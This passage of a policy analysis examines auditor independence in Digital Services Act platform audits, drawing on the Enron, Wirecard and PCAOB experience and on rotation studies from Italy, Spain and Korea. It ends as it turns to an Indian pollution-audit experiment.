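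FTI was less strict about the deadline for X's first risk assessment. It found that X had finished the assessment after the legal deadline and was therefore "non-compliant", but it recorded the conclusion as "positive with comments", a label meant for platforms that comply.

### Disclaimers during investigations

The European Contact Group is an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. In a position paper that Albert describes, it advised auditors that they should often decline to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. The group said the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. In the first round of audits, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers of opinion on systemic risk for this reason.

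The audits can have large gaps. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook and that KPMG skipped six for TikTok. In the second round, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of the number of investigations. BDO faced the same difficulty at X and gave a negative overall opinion, explaining that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". By KPMG's count, the Commission had opened 15 investigations under the Act, so auditors who follow the guidance leave out many of the duties that concern the regulator most.

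Holznagel argues that these disclaimers have no legal basis, because no provision lets auditors skip a duty that the Commission is investigating. The platforms had not obstructed the work either. EY wrote that Meta, Facebook's owner, had cooperated fully. The delegated regulation also requires extra tests when an auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance. Holznagel considers the opening of an investigation a good reason for doubt, and therefore for more testing.

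The auditors' argument has some force where a duty is vague and the Commission has not yet explained what it expects, but it is weaker for duties that an auditor can test directly. BDO gave no conclusion on X's advertising repository, the public database in which users and researchers should be able to look up the platform's advertisements, although outsiders had already tested it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes a study in which a researcher randomly sampled 250 advertisements that X had shown to users in France and found only 58% of them in the repository's search results. The Commission's own tests in February 2025, during the period BDO was auditing, showed that the repository's interface for automated access was still malfunctioning.

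BDO said it had too little documentation about the reasons for the Commission's proceedings. But the Commission had sent X its preliminary findings on the repository in July 2024, and Article 37 requires a platform to give its auditor all relevant data.

A disclaimer is the safest choice for an auditor that wants to keep its client, because the auditor avoids accusing the platform of a breach and no later Commission decision can prove the auditor wrong. The platform also benefits, because the auditor gives no opinion on the points where the platform is most likely to be fined. The Commission can still investigate, but without the additional evidence that the audit was meant to provide.

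### Who decides what the law means

Someone has to decide what the law requires before an auditor can judge whether a platform complies. Article 23, for example, applies to users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content but doesn't define "frequently". Holznagel found that EY left such questions to Meta when it audited Facebook. Their contract stated that EY would not provide "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. BDO's report likewise makes X responsible for interpretations and benchmarks.

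EY copied the text of each provision into its report as the audit criterion and added Meta's definition where there was one. For example, Meta defined "frequently" as seven infringements in a year, after which it would block the user's content in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel calls this surprisingly friendly to offenders. He found no case in the Facebook audit where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

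The Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer a version of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling users. Non-profit groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not remember a user's choice of this version, which may breach the Act. EY's audit did not mention the problem, perhaps because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

The Commission's own rules are partly to blame. The delegated regulation requires auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its benchmarks, and treats criticism of those benchmarks as a comment rather than a finding of breach. Holznagel replies that the platform may supply measurements but may not decide what the law means, since the audit under Article 37 assesses compliance with the Act. That seems the better reading, but an auditor who wants to avoid a dispute with its client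 can find support in the regulation for accepting the platform's interpretation.

### Is payment by the platform to blame?

Auditors might have been just as cautious if someone else had hired them. Articles 34 and 35 are new and have no settled benchmarks, so auditors mainly checked procedures. According to Albert, for example, auditors in at least three first-round audits recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. The auditors did not say in any of the three that the platform should have assessed a particular feature before launching it.

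The pattern of negative conclusions supports this explanation. In the second round, auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, 9% received a negative conclusion and another 17% received no conclusion, according to KPMG's figures. The platforms chose and paid the auditors in both cases, so payment alone cannot explain the difference.

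However, vague duties and payment by the client may reinforce each other. An auditor has little room for leniency when a notice was plainly late, but when the law requires a measure to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", a sympathetic auditor can give the client the benefit of the doubt in good faith, much as the auditors in the experiment by Moore and colleagues did.

Another possible explanation, which Albert suspects, is that auditors fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. This fear is partly tied to the client relationship. BDO accepts no responsibility for its report to anyone except X, as far as the law allows. If that clause holds, BDO has more reason to fear a claim from X over unjustified criticism than a claim from the public over unjustified approval.

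Inexperience explains less, though it probably accounts for some thin testing in the first round and for FTI's inconsistent labels. The disclaimers followed a considered policy and continued in the second round, when most auditors were examining the same platform again. FTI was as new to these audits as the others and still reached conclusions during an investigation. X may also have complied less than other platforms, as Holznagel acknowledges, which would explain some of FTI's apparent strictness.

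Changing who pays the auditor would leave some of these problems in place. An auditor appointed by the Commission would face the same vague duties and might still refuse to interpret them. But X could not have replaced that auditor after a critical report, and the audit contract would not have let X decide what the law meant unless the Commission had agreed.

### How the Commission has responded

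On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's "verified" checkmarks deceived users, that its advertising repository was inadequate and that it had unlawfully restricted researchers' access to data. BDO had reached no conclusion on any of the three in the report it completed three months earlier.

X defended its advertising repository partly with a claim about the conclusions of its independent audit. The European Commission considered the claim but still found a breach, and it cited the 2024 audit report in its own reasoning about the repository's search tool. A platform therefore can't count on an audit as a defence, and the regulator can use the audit as evidence.

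The decision did not penalise X for changing auditor or for rejecting FTI's recommendations. The Commission's investigation of systemic risks at X was still open two years after it began, so there was no official finding to check FTI's negative conclusions against. When Albert wrote, shortly after the fine, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold a conclusion because of an investigation.

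## What financial auditing failures and reforms showed

Listed companies chose and paid their auditors long before the Digital Services Act gave platforms the same power. After large failures, American and European lawmakers generally kept this arrangement and added safeguards. Enron's auditor failed just before the main American reforms, and Wirecard's auditor failed long after Europe had adopted similar rules.

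### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Its managers had used off-balance-sheet partnerships to hide debt and inflate profits. The auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Some of that other work was advice on the partnerships, so Andersen was auditing accounting it had helped to design. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of the partnerships, according to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry by a committee of Enron's board.

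Andersen knew that Enron was a risky client. In February 2001 its executives discussed Enron's off-balance-sheet financing and considered dropping the company, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. Andersen later called the meeting a standard annual review. Fox News (2015) reported that the executives thought Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and that they could manage the risks. They kept the client. A month later Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass was an in-house expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In August the Enron executive Sherron Watkins warned a friend at Andersen about the hidden debt. Investigators later found an Andersen memo recording her concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices*.

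In October 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, opened an inquiry into Enron. Enron's auditor, Andersen, said that David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, then organised an effort to destroy documents that lasted two weeks. According to Fox News, Duncan told investigators that the effort began with a memo from one of Andersen's lawyers. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

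In its defence, reproduced in Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), Andersen admitted an error of judgement about one partnership and said that Enron had withheld information about another. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, also argued that Enron brought in less than 1% of the income of a $10 billion firm, though Enron mattered far more to the Houston office, and to Duncan, than to the firm as a whole. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* cites reports that Andersen's partners had gained stronger personal financial incentives and its local offices more independence, which made it harder for head office to enforce standards.

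### Wirecard and EY

Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash and half its revenue did not exist. EY had given Wirecard's accounts clean opinions for more than a decade, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). The missing cash was supposedly in trust accounts at Asian banks. Asking a bank directly to confirm a balance is one of the most basic steps in an audit, but the Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore to confirm balances of up to €1 billion, and had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.

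In April 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duty in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from new audits of companies "of public interest", but let it renew existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits* reports that five current and former EY auditors faced fines of between €23,000 and €300,000. APAS did not formally decide whether EY had acted with intent or negligence. The answer could greatly affect how much EY owed, because German law at the time capped a negligent auditor's liability to a listed client at €4 million.

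EY's fine was a quarter of the €2 million yearly fee in the earlier worked example, but its commercial losses were probably much larger. Commerzbank, DWS and KfW all moved their audits to other firms, and by April 2023 EY had won no significant new audit client in Germany since the scandal. This supports DeAngelo's argument that auditors have a reputation to lose, although EY's losses came only after the company it audited had collapsed.

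### What payment by the client explains

Payment by the client best explains why Andersen gave in on problems it had seen. Andersen discussed Enron's future fees at the same meeting where it decided whether to keep Enron as a client, and it reassigned Bass after Enron complained. Fraud explains another part of the audit failure, since having someone else pay the auditor would not have revealed what Enron's managers hid. Andersen's destruction of documents was a separate kind of misconduct, and an auditor working for a regulator might also try to hide its mistakes once investigators arrived.

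The evidence from Wirecard suggests that fraud and poor audit work mattered more than who paid the auditor. False documents can fool any auditor that doesn't contact the bank. Payment may still have played a part, because asking the bank directly implies that the client could be lying, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed may be reluctant to insist. But the findings by APAS, Germany's audit regulator, do not establish that EY, Wirecard's auditor, held back for this reason.

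### Directors who hire the auditor

The United States responded to Enron, and to a similar fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act made each listed company's audit committee, which must consist of independent directors, directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. In the EU, the audit committee usually recommends an auditor and the shareholders appoint it. The company still pays the auditor, but the managers who prepared the accounts no longer formally choose who checks them.

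Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by a former accounting professor. A committee can protect the auditor only if its members are willing to oppose the managers and then stay on the committee. The departures that Lennox found suggest that this was difficult before the Act.

This safeguard would also be weaker in audits of harm to the public, because an audit committee represents shareholders and not the people at risk. Independent directors would still have some reason to want an honest audit, since they need to know about legal risks.

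### Limits on other services and on dependence

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also bans an auditor from selling certain services to the companies it audits, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, internal auditing and legal work. The auditor may still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it. The EU has its own list of banned services and caps fees for the permitted ones at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

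The earlier model, with the same illustrative profit margin and renewal chances, gives a rough estimate that a critical report on Enron would have cost Andersen about $21 million in expected profit, or $10 million without the consulting and other work. A ban on other services would therefore have roughly halved the incentive to be lenient and removed the self-review problem, but the audit fee alone would still have given Enron considerable leverage.

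Evidence that selling non-audit services to audit clients corrupts audits is mixed. In 2001, companies in the United States began to publish what they paid their auditors, and Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied about 3,000 of these disclosures. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, a common sign of adjusted earnings. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged the result, which largely disappeared when they used different measures and better accounted for companies' performance.

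DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) looked instead at more than 1,100 companies in financial distress and found that auditors with higher non-audit fees were no less likely to warn that a company might not survive. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined corrections to company accounts and found fewer where the auditor had sold more tax advice, perhaps because the auditor knew the company better. None of these studies assigned fees at random, so unmeasured differences between companies could hide a bias or create the appearance of one. Still, the case for banning all non-audit services is weaker than Enron alone would suggest.

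A separate EU rule limits an auditor's dependence on one client. If a listed company, bank or insurer provides more than 15% of an auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss the threat to independence with it. The committee then considers whether another auditor should review the work before the report comes out. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue for up to two more years.

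Enron would not have come close to this threshold, because the rule counts the income of the whole audit firm rather than of one office or partner. The rule matters more for small specialists. A €2 million platform audit would provide 20% of the income of an auditor that earns €10 million, but only a very small share at one of the largest accounting firms.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte's review of Andersen, published in January 2002, was favourable. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced peer review of listed companies' auditors with oversight by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them.

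The board's money comes mainly from a levy on listed companies. Each company with shares worth more than $75 million pays in proportion to its market value, according to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Investment funds pay at a reduced rate, and brokers pay separately. Listed companies' share of the levy for 2026 is $280.3 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). If the total value of the market is about $75 trillion, a company worth $75 billion would owe roughly $280,000. It owes the same amount whichever auditor it hires and whatever the inspectors find. If it doesn't pay, its auditor generally may not sign a clean opinion.

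Every year the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. It chooses most of the audits to review because they look risky and the rest at random, and the firm has no say. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the staff. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and then send a written comment, and the firm can reply. The most serious faults go into Part I.A of the public report, which lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence.

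A Part I.A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can establish that an auditor failed to confirm a bank balance, but usually not whether the money existed, so an inspection is less than a full backcheck. The reports also omit the companies' names, so investors can't tell whose audit was deficient.

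### Whether inspection improves audits

Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so researchers could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, did this for foreign companies with shares listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about companies' survival and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences did not exist before the inspections began, and they appeared even among auditors the board had not yet visited, so the possibility of an inspection seems to have been enough to change behaviour. Countries that blocked the inspectors may have differed in other ways, but those differences could explain the results only if they emerged at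 about the time inspections began.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compared auditors by how many faults inspectors had found in their audits of internal controls. Auditors with more faults later issued more adverse opinions on controls. The increase was concentrated among clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so the auditors seem to have become more accurate, not just harsher. They also charged more, which is consistent with their doing more work.

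Inspection can also shrink the supply of auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left tended to be lower quality, and their former clients got stricter auditors.

The board's own deficiency rates are harder to interpret because inspectors look for risky audits, so the rates overstate how common deficiencies are among audits in general. The rate across all inspected firms rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024 (Ho, 2025, *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*). The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

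| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The four largest firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year, when the earlier trend suggested 14% to 17%. Kramer puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. The other possible explanations are better audits, a different method of inspection, or a more lenient regulator. The final reports were also dated up to two months apart, which Kramer takes as a sign that some firms may have persuaded the PCAOB or the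 SEC to remove findings.

Kramer admits that this is speculation. The decline began under the previous board, and BDO's rate had already fallen by 26 percentage points in 2024. But the law keeps exchanges between inspectors and audit firms confidential, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Among auditors of brokers, the group Kowaleski studied, inspectors still faulted 66% of the audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

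### Political pressure on the inspectors

The levy frees the PCAOB from having to please the firms it inspects, but the SEC appoints its members and must approve its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, according to Kramer. It also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. For 2027 the board has adopted a budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. That would be about 12% less than the 2025 budget.

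In August 2026 the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspections to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control, with reviews of individual audits as supporting evidence. The law already requires inspectors to examine both (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7214*). Logothetis argues that bad audits usually come from bad systems, and Andersen's treatment of Bass fits that view. However, the board may publish criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. A shift towards quality control could therefore leave the public with less information, although Logothetis says this is not the intention.

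Britain has also moved away from creating a stronger audit regulator. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, ministers promised to replace the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors, with a more powerful body. The government has scrapped the Audit Reform Bill, according to ICAEW's *Prepare for 2026* (2026). The FRC has instead changed its own procedure so that it can respond to poor audits in more ways (Umesh, *FRC updates UK audit enforcement rules with wider resolution options*, 2026).

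### What the Digital Services Act adopted

The DSA took over some of these safeguards and left out others.

| Safeguard | Financial auditing | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Hire the auditor (US) or recommend one (EU) | No such role; the platform's compliance officers supervise the audit |
| Limits on other services | Banned list; the EU also caps fees for the rest | Ban on services related to the audit, for 12 months before and after |
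| Limit on dependence on one client | 15% threshold (EU) | None |
| Published fees | Yes | Not required |
| Regular inspection of auditors | PCAOB, FRC and other national regulators | None |

Researchers also can't test whether fees are linked to lenient platform audits while those fees stay secret. Frankel and colleagues could run that test on financial audits only because companies had to publish their audit fees.

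The most serious gap is the lack of an inspector. The Commission can demand information from a platform's auditor when it investigates the platform, but the Act makes nobody responsible for regularly checking auditors' files, publishing the results or barring auditors who do poor work. An inspector could have asked BDO why it reached no conclusion on X's advertising repository, and what evidence supported its finding that X had followed the independence rules. It could also have corrected FTI's "positive with comments" conclusion on a duty that X had breached.

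Only 23 platforms had audits in the second round, so such an inspector could read every file, while the PCAOB reads only a sample. But PCAOB inspectors compare an auditor's work with detailed standards, and an inspector of platform audits would first need the Commission to settle what duties such as Article 35 require.

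## Rotation, fixed terms and protection from dismissal

Inspectors find out that an auditor was lenient only after the report has been issued. Rotation is meant to make leniency less tempting by limiting how long an auditor can earn fees from one client. The EU has set such a limit for financial audits, while the United States considered one and dropped it. A law can also guarantee the auditor a minimum term, so that the client can't respond to a critical report by switching auditors.

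### How the EU limits an auditor's time with a client

The European Union's Regulation 537/2014 applies to audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. Its mildest rule is partner rotation, under which the audit firm keeps the client but its lead partners must leave the audit after seven years and stay off it for at least three.

Partner rotation does not change the firm's income from the client, but it can affect how partners behave. According to *The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping* (2024), Lennox and colleagues found in 2014 that partners about to leave a client were more likely to propose corrections to its accounts. A new partner has to learn about the client, and *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* reports higher fees and later audit reports just after a change.

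The audit firm itself may serve for at most ten years, including renewals. During the four-year cooling-off period that follows, neither the firm nor any member of its network in the EU may audit the company. If an auditor returns after a break of less than four years, its earlier years still count towards the limit, according to guidelines from CEAOB, the committee of EU audit regulators.

National governments may shorten the ten-year limit or extend it to up to 20 years for companies that put the audit out to public tender, and up to 24 for those that hire at least two firms to produce a joint report. In exceptional cases the regulator can add another two years.

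In a tender, the audit committee must recommend at least two candidates and justify its preference. The current auditor may bid and win again unless it has reached the final limit on its tenure. Compulsory re-tendering makes the company compare alternatives, but it also gives an auditor who wants to stay a strong reason to please the client just before the decision.

In a joint audit, a company that wants a lenient report has to persuade two firms instead of one. If it replaces one, the other still knows the company's history. But each firm may leave the difficult work to the other, and both depend on the same client for future fees. France, the best-known example of compulsory joint audits, also guarantees auditors a minimum term, so a simple comparison with other countries can't separate the effects of the two rules.

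### Fresh eyes or lost knowledge

Supporters of rotation argue that long relationships create familiarity and that an auditor with fewer years left has less income to protect. They also expect an auditor to be more careful when a competitor will soon take over the work. The PCAOB quoted the view that Andersen would have dealt with Enron differently if it had known another firm was arriving the following year.

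Opponents of mandatory rotation reply that a new auditor knows less about the client and has to rely more on what its managers say. An auditor who must eventually leave also has less reason to learn about the client. And audit firms must keep replacing the clients they lose to rotation, which may reward a reputation for being easy to work with.

In the United States, the PCAOB (2011) asked for comments on compulsory firm rotation. Its chairman, James Doty, said that any serious discussion must consider the "fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". The board received more than 600 comments, 96% of them opposed, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act* (2013). Companies, audit committees and accounting firms led the opposition. They would have borne most of the cost, so the count is weak evidence about whether rotation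 works.

Companies that had changed auditors objected to the cost, which they put at between $500,000 and more than $5 million. In a 2003 government study, nearly all the larger audit firms expected the first year of an audit to cost them over 20% more than later years. Disney wrote that only four firms could audit a company like it. Procter & Gamble used all four, one as its auditor and three as consultants, so rotation would have required it to choose its next auditor years in advance and stop buying consulting from that firm.

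In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill to prohibit the PCAOB from requiring rotation, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The bill would also have stopped the board from assigning particular auditors to companies. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project* reports that the Senate had not acted on the bill when Doty announced in February 2014 that the board was no longer pursuing rotation.

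### Italy's long experience

Italy introduced compulsory rotation in 1975 and applied it to all listed companies from the mid-1980s. Under the original rule, an auditor served a three-year term, which the company could renew twice. After nine years the company had to hire a different firm.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2013), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, used this system to test whether the hope of renewal makes auditors lenient. If it does, audits should be stricter in the third term, when no renewal is possible. They used data from 1985 to 2004 on 171 non-financial companies. They estimated how much working capital each company should have needed for its sales and compared this with the figure in its accounts. A company that overstates its stock or the money customers owe it will show too much working capital and too much profit.

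Companies reported less of this excess in the auditor's third term than in its first. The average difference was 1.2% of sales, or €12 million for a company with sales of €1 billion. Investors also seemed to put more trust in earnings reported during the last term.

In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) reached a much less favourable conclusion. New auditors discounted their fees by 16% and worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year, so they earned over a quarter less per hour. Their later fees more than made up for the discount. Outgoing auditors worked no less in their final year but charged 7% more than normal. Companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a rotation than in later years.

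The two studies found much the same pattern, with better audits late in the relationship, but they explain it differently. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta attribute it to the auditor no longer having any hope of renewal, while Cameran, Francis and colleagues attribute it to the auditor's growing knowledge. Simple averages from the earlier study favour the first explanation, since they show no significant improvement between the first term and the second, when an auditor should already have learned a great deal. But 58% of the disciplinary measures that Italy's market regulator took against audit partners concerned the first three years with a client, which suggests that inexperience matters too.

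Since 2006, Italian auditors have served a single, nonrenewable nine-year term. This change makes it possible to test the two explanations against each other. Audits in the first six years should have improved after the change if the hope of renewal was the main problem, but should have changed little if the main problem was a lack of knowledge.

Other Italian research is just as divided. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation*, a study of Spain, reports that Corbella and colleagues (2015) found that audits improved after a change of firm, but only among clients of smaller audit firms. Horton and colleagues (2020) found that rotating the firm added nothing to the effect of rotating the partner.

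### The Spanish rule that never applied

Spain repealed its mandatory rotation rule before any company had to change auditor because of it, as *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain* (Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2007) shows. The 1988 law set a limit of nine years, so the first compulsory changes would have come in 1997, but Spain repealed the rule in 1995. Opponents of rotation have often wrongly cited Spain as a country that tried it and gave up. In 2002, for example, the head of the American accountants' institute told Congress that Spain had dropped the requirement after determining that it did not achieve its goals.

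The EU regulation finally brought mandatory rotation to Spain, where a company can keep its auditor for ten years, plus four if it moves to a joint audit. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* covers Spanish listed companies from 2011 to 2018 and reports that changes of auditor became more common after the reform. New auditors charged less than the firms they replaced, whether the change was compulsory or voluntary, and after the reform the discounts continued into the second and third years. Lower fees leave less money for the first year, when learning about a new client costs the auditor most, though they do not prove that the audits were poor.

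### Why a maximum term does not stop opinion shopping

Regulation 537/2014 guarantees an auditor only one year, unless a national government requires more, so a company that dislikes its auditor's report in the second year can change firms without waiting for the ten-year maximum. A maximum term can even help a company shop for a better opinion, because investors find it harder to spot a suspicious change of auditor when changes are routine.

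South Korea tried both a minimum and a maximum term for auditors. From 1997, companies on its main stock exchange had to keep each auditor for at least three years, and the rule extended to its second exchange in 2002. From 2006, all listed companies also had to change auditor after six years. The financial regulator soon objected to the cost of rotation, and parliament voted in 2009 to abolish the six-year limit.

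*The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping* examined 1,877 Korean companies between 2000 and 2009. It used a version of Lennox's method, which counted a company as opinion shopping if it chose the auditor less likely to give it an unfavourable report. The minimum term lowered the probability of opinion shopping by about 14 percentage points. Adding the maximum term raised it by about the same amount, so the two rules together had no significant effect.

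This is fairly direct evidence against relying on a maximum term, but it has weaknesses. The method classed 47% of the observations as opinion shopping, but companies choosing at random would produce a similar share, so many of the companies it flagged were probably not opinion shopping. The only companies subject to neither rule were those on the second exchange in 2000 and 2001. The effect of the maximum term was only marginally significant once the analysis allowed for differences between years.

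Korean research on companies' accounts also gives rotation little support. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) found no significant change in audit quality among companies that had to change auditor. Audit fees and hours rose, even at companies that did not have to change auditor.

### How a fixed term changes the incentive

If the client can't end the contract early, a critical report doesn't reduce the auditor's income until the next renewal. The table shows the effect of four rules in the earlier example, where the auditor earns a profit of €0.4 million a year from one client. As before, a critical report lowers the chance of the next renewal from 90% to 50%, whether that renewal is for one year or five.

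| Rule | Cost of a critical report in year 1 | In year 5 | In year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly renewal, no limit | €0.80 million | €0.80 million | €0.80 million |
| Yearly renewal, ten-year limit | €0.67 million | €0.51 million | €0.15 million |
| Two five-year terms | €0.41 million | €0.61 million | €0 |
| One ten-year term, no renewal | €0 | €0 | €0 |

A renewable term only delays the pressure on the auditor to please the client. With two five-year terms, the auditor has more to lose in year 5 than under yearly renewal with a ten-year limit, because the client is about to decide on five years of fees at once. Only a non-renewable term stops the client from using renewal to reward or punish the auditor.

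Evidence from Belgium, where auditors serve renewable three-year terms, does not fully fit this model. Vanstraelen (2000) found that auditors there were more likely to issue unfavourable opinions in the last year of a term, when the model predicts the most pressure to be lenient. Auditors may have learned enough by then to find more problems, or may already have expected to lose the client.

A minimum term also protects lenient auditors. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) examined Korean companies that had to keep their auditor but would probably have done so anyway, because a new one was more likely to criticise them. These companies received more favourable opinions than others under the same rule. That result partly follows from how the study identified them, but their accounts also showed more signs of manipulation. Once free to choose, they were more likely to keep the same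 auditor. A ban on renewal would have stopped them from rewarding the auditor with reappointment, but it would not have prevented leniency during the term.

### What protection from dismissal needs

A fixed term gives the auditor little protection if the client can dismiss it early. The law would have to limit dismissal to serious causes, such as proven incompetence, a conflict of interest or the loss of a licence, and state that disagreement with the auditor's conclusions is not a valid cause. The client should have to prove the cause to the regulator before the auditor leaves, because another firm may have finished the audit by the time a court finds the dismissal unlawful.

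The rules should also cover resignations, because a client can make an auditor's work so unpleasant that the auditor resigns. When a financial auditor in the EU resigns or is dismissed during an engagement, Regulation 537/2014 requires national authorities to tell the audit regulator and adequately explain why. The regulator can then at least ask why an auditor left soon after a critical report.

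A client that cannot dismiss its auditor might try to cut the audit budget instead. Spain's rules on financial audits require the client and auditor to agree on the fee for the whole contract period before the work begins. For platform audits, the contract would also need a way to pay for extra work, since an auditor can't know years in advance how many tests a new feature or a suspected breach will require.

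With a fixed term, a company with a slow or careless auditor would have to keep it for years unless the fault was serious enough to justify dismissal. Someone other than the client therefore needs the power to remove a bad auditor, which requires a regulator that regularly inspects audits.

### The ten-year limit for platform auditors

The Digital Services Act limits how long an auditor can work for a platform but does not protect it from dismissal before then. In the worked example, a ten-year limit reduces what an auditor stands to lose by issuing a critical report in its first year by only about a sixth. That is too little protection. X replaced FTI after a single audit, and the limit had no bearing on that decision.

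The Act's limit also lacks some of the safeguards in Regulation 537/2014. It covers only consecutive years, so a platform might argue that a one-year break restarts the count. It does not require partners to rotate during the ten years. It also does not require the old auditor to share its earlier findings with the new one, although the Regulation requires this for financial audits. Sharing them would reduce the loss of knowledge at each change.

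A single term of about five years, with no renewal and no dismissal without the Commission's agreement, would protect platform auditors much better. The Italian evidence on the first three years is a reason not to make the term much shorter, since platforms would then always have auditors who were still learning. A bad choice of auditor would do more harm if the term were much longer. No study has tested this design on platforms, so the exact length is a matter of judgement.

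Even then, the platform would still choose the auditor. An audit firm could hope to win its next contract from another platform, perhaps one with the same owner. It could also sell consulting to its former client after the Act's 12-month ban ended. If a platform had to keep its auditor for five years, it would have even more reason to pick a lenient one.

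## What happened when someone else chose or paid the auditor

Term limits and fixed terms leave the audited firm free to pick its auditor. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, an Indian state regulator, that took this choice away from about half of the industrial plants in the sample. They describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

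### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the board. Before the experiment, every plant chose and paid its own auditor.

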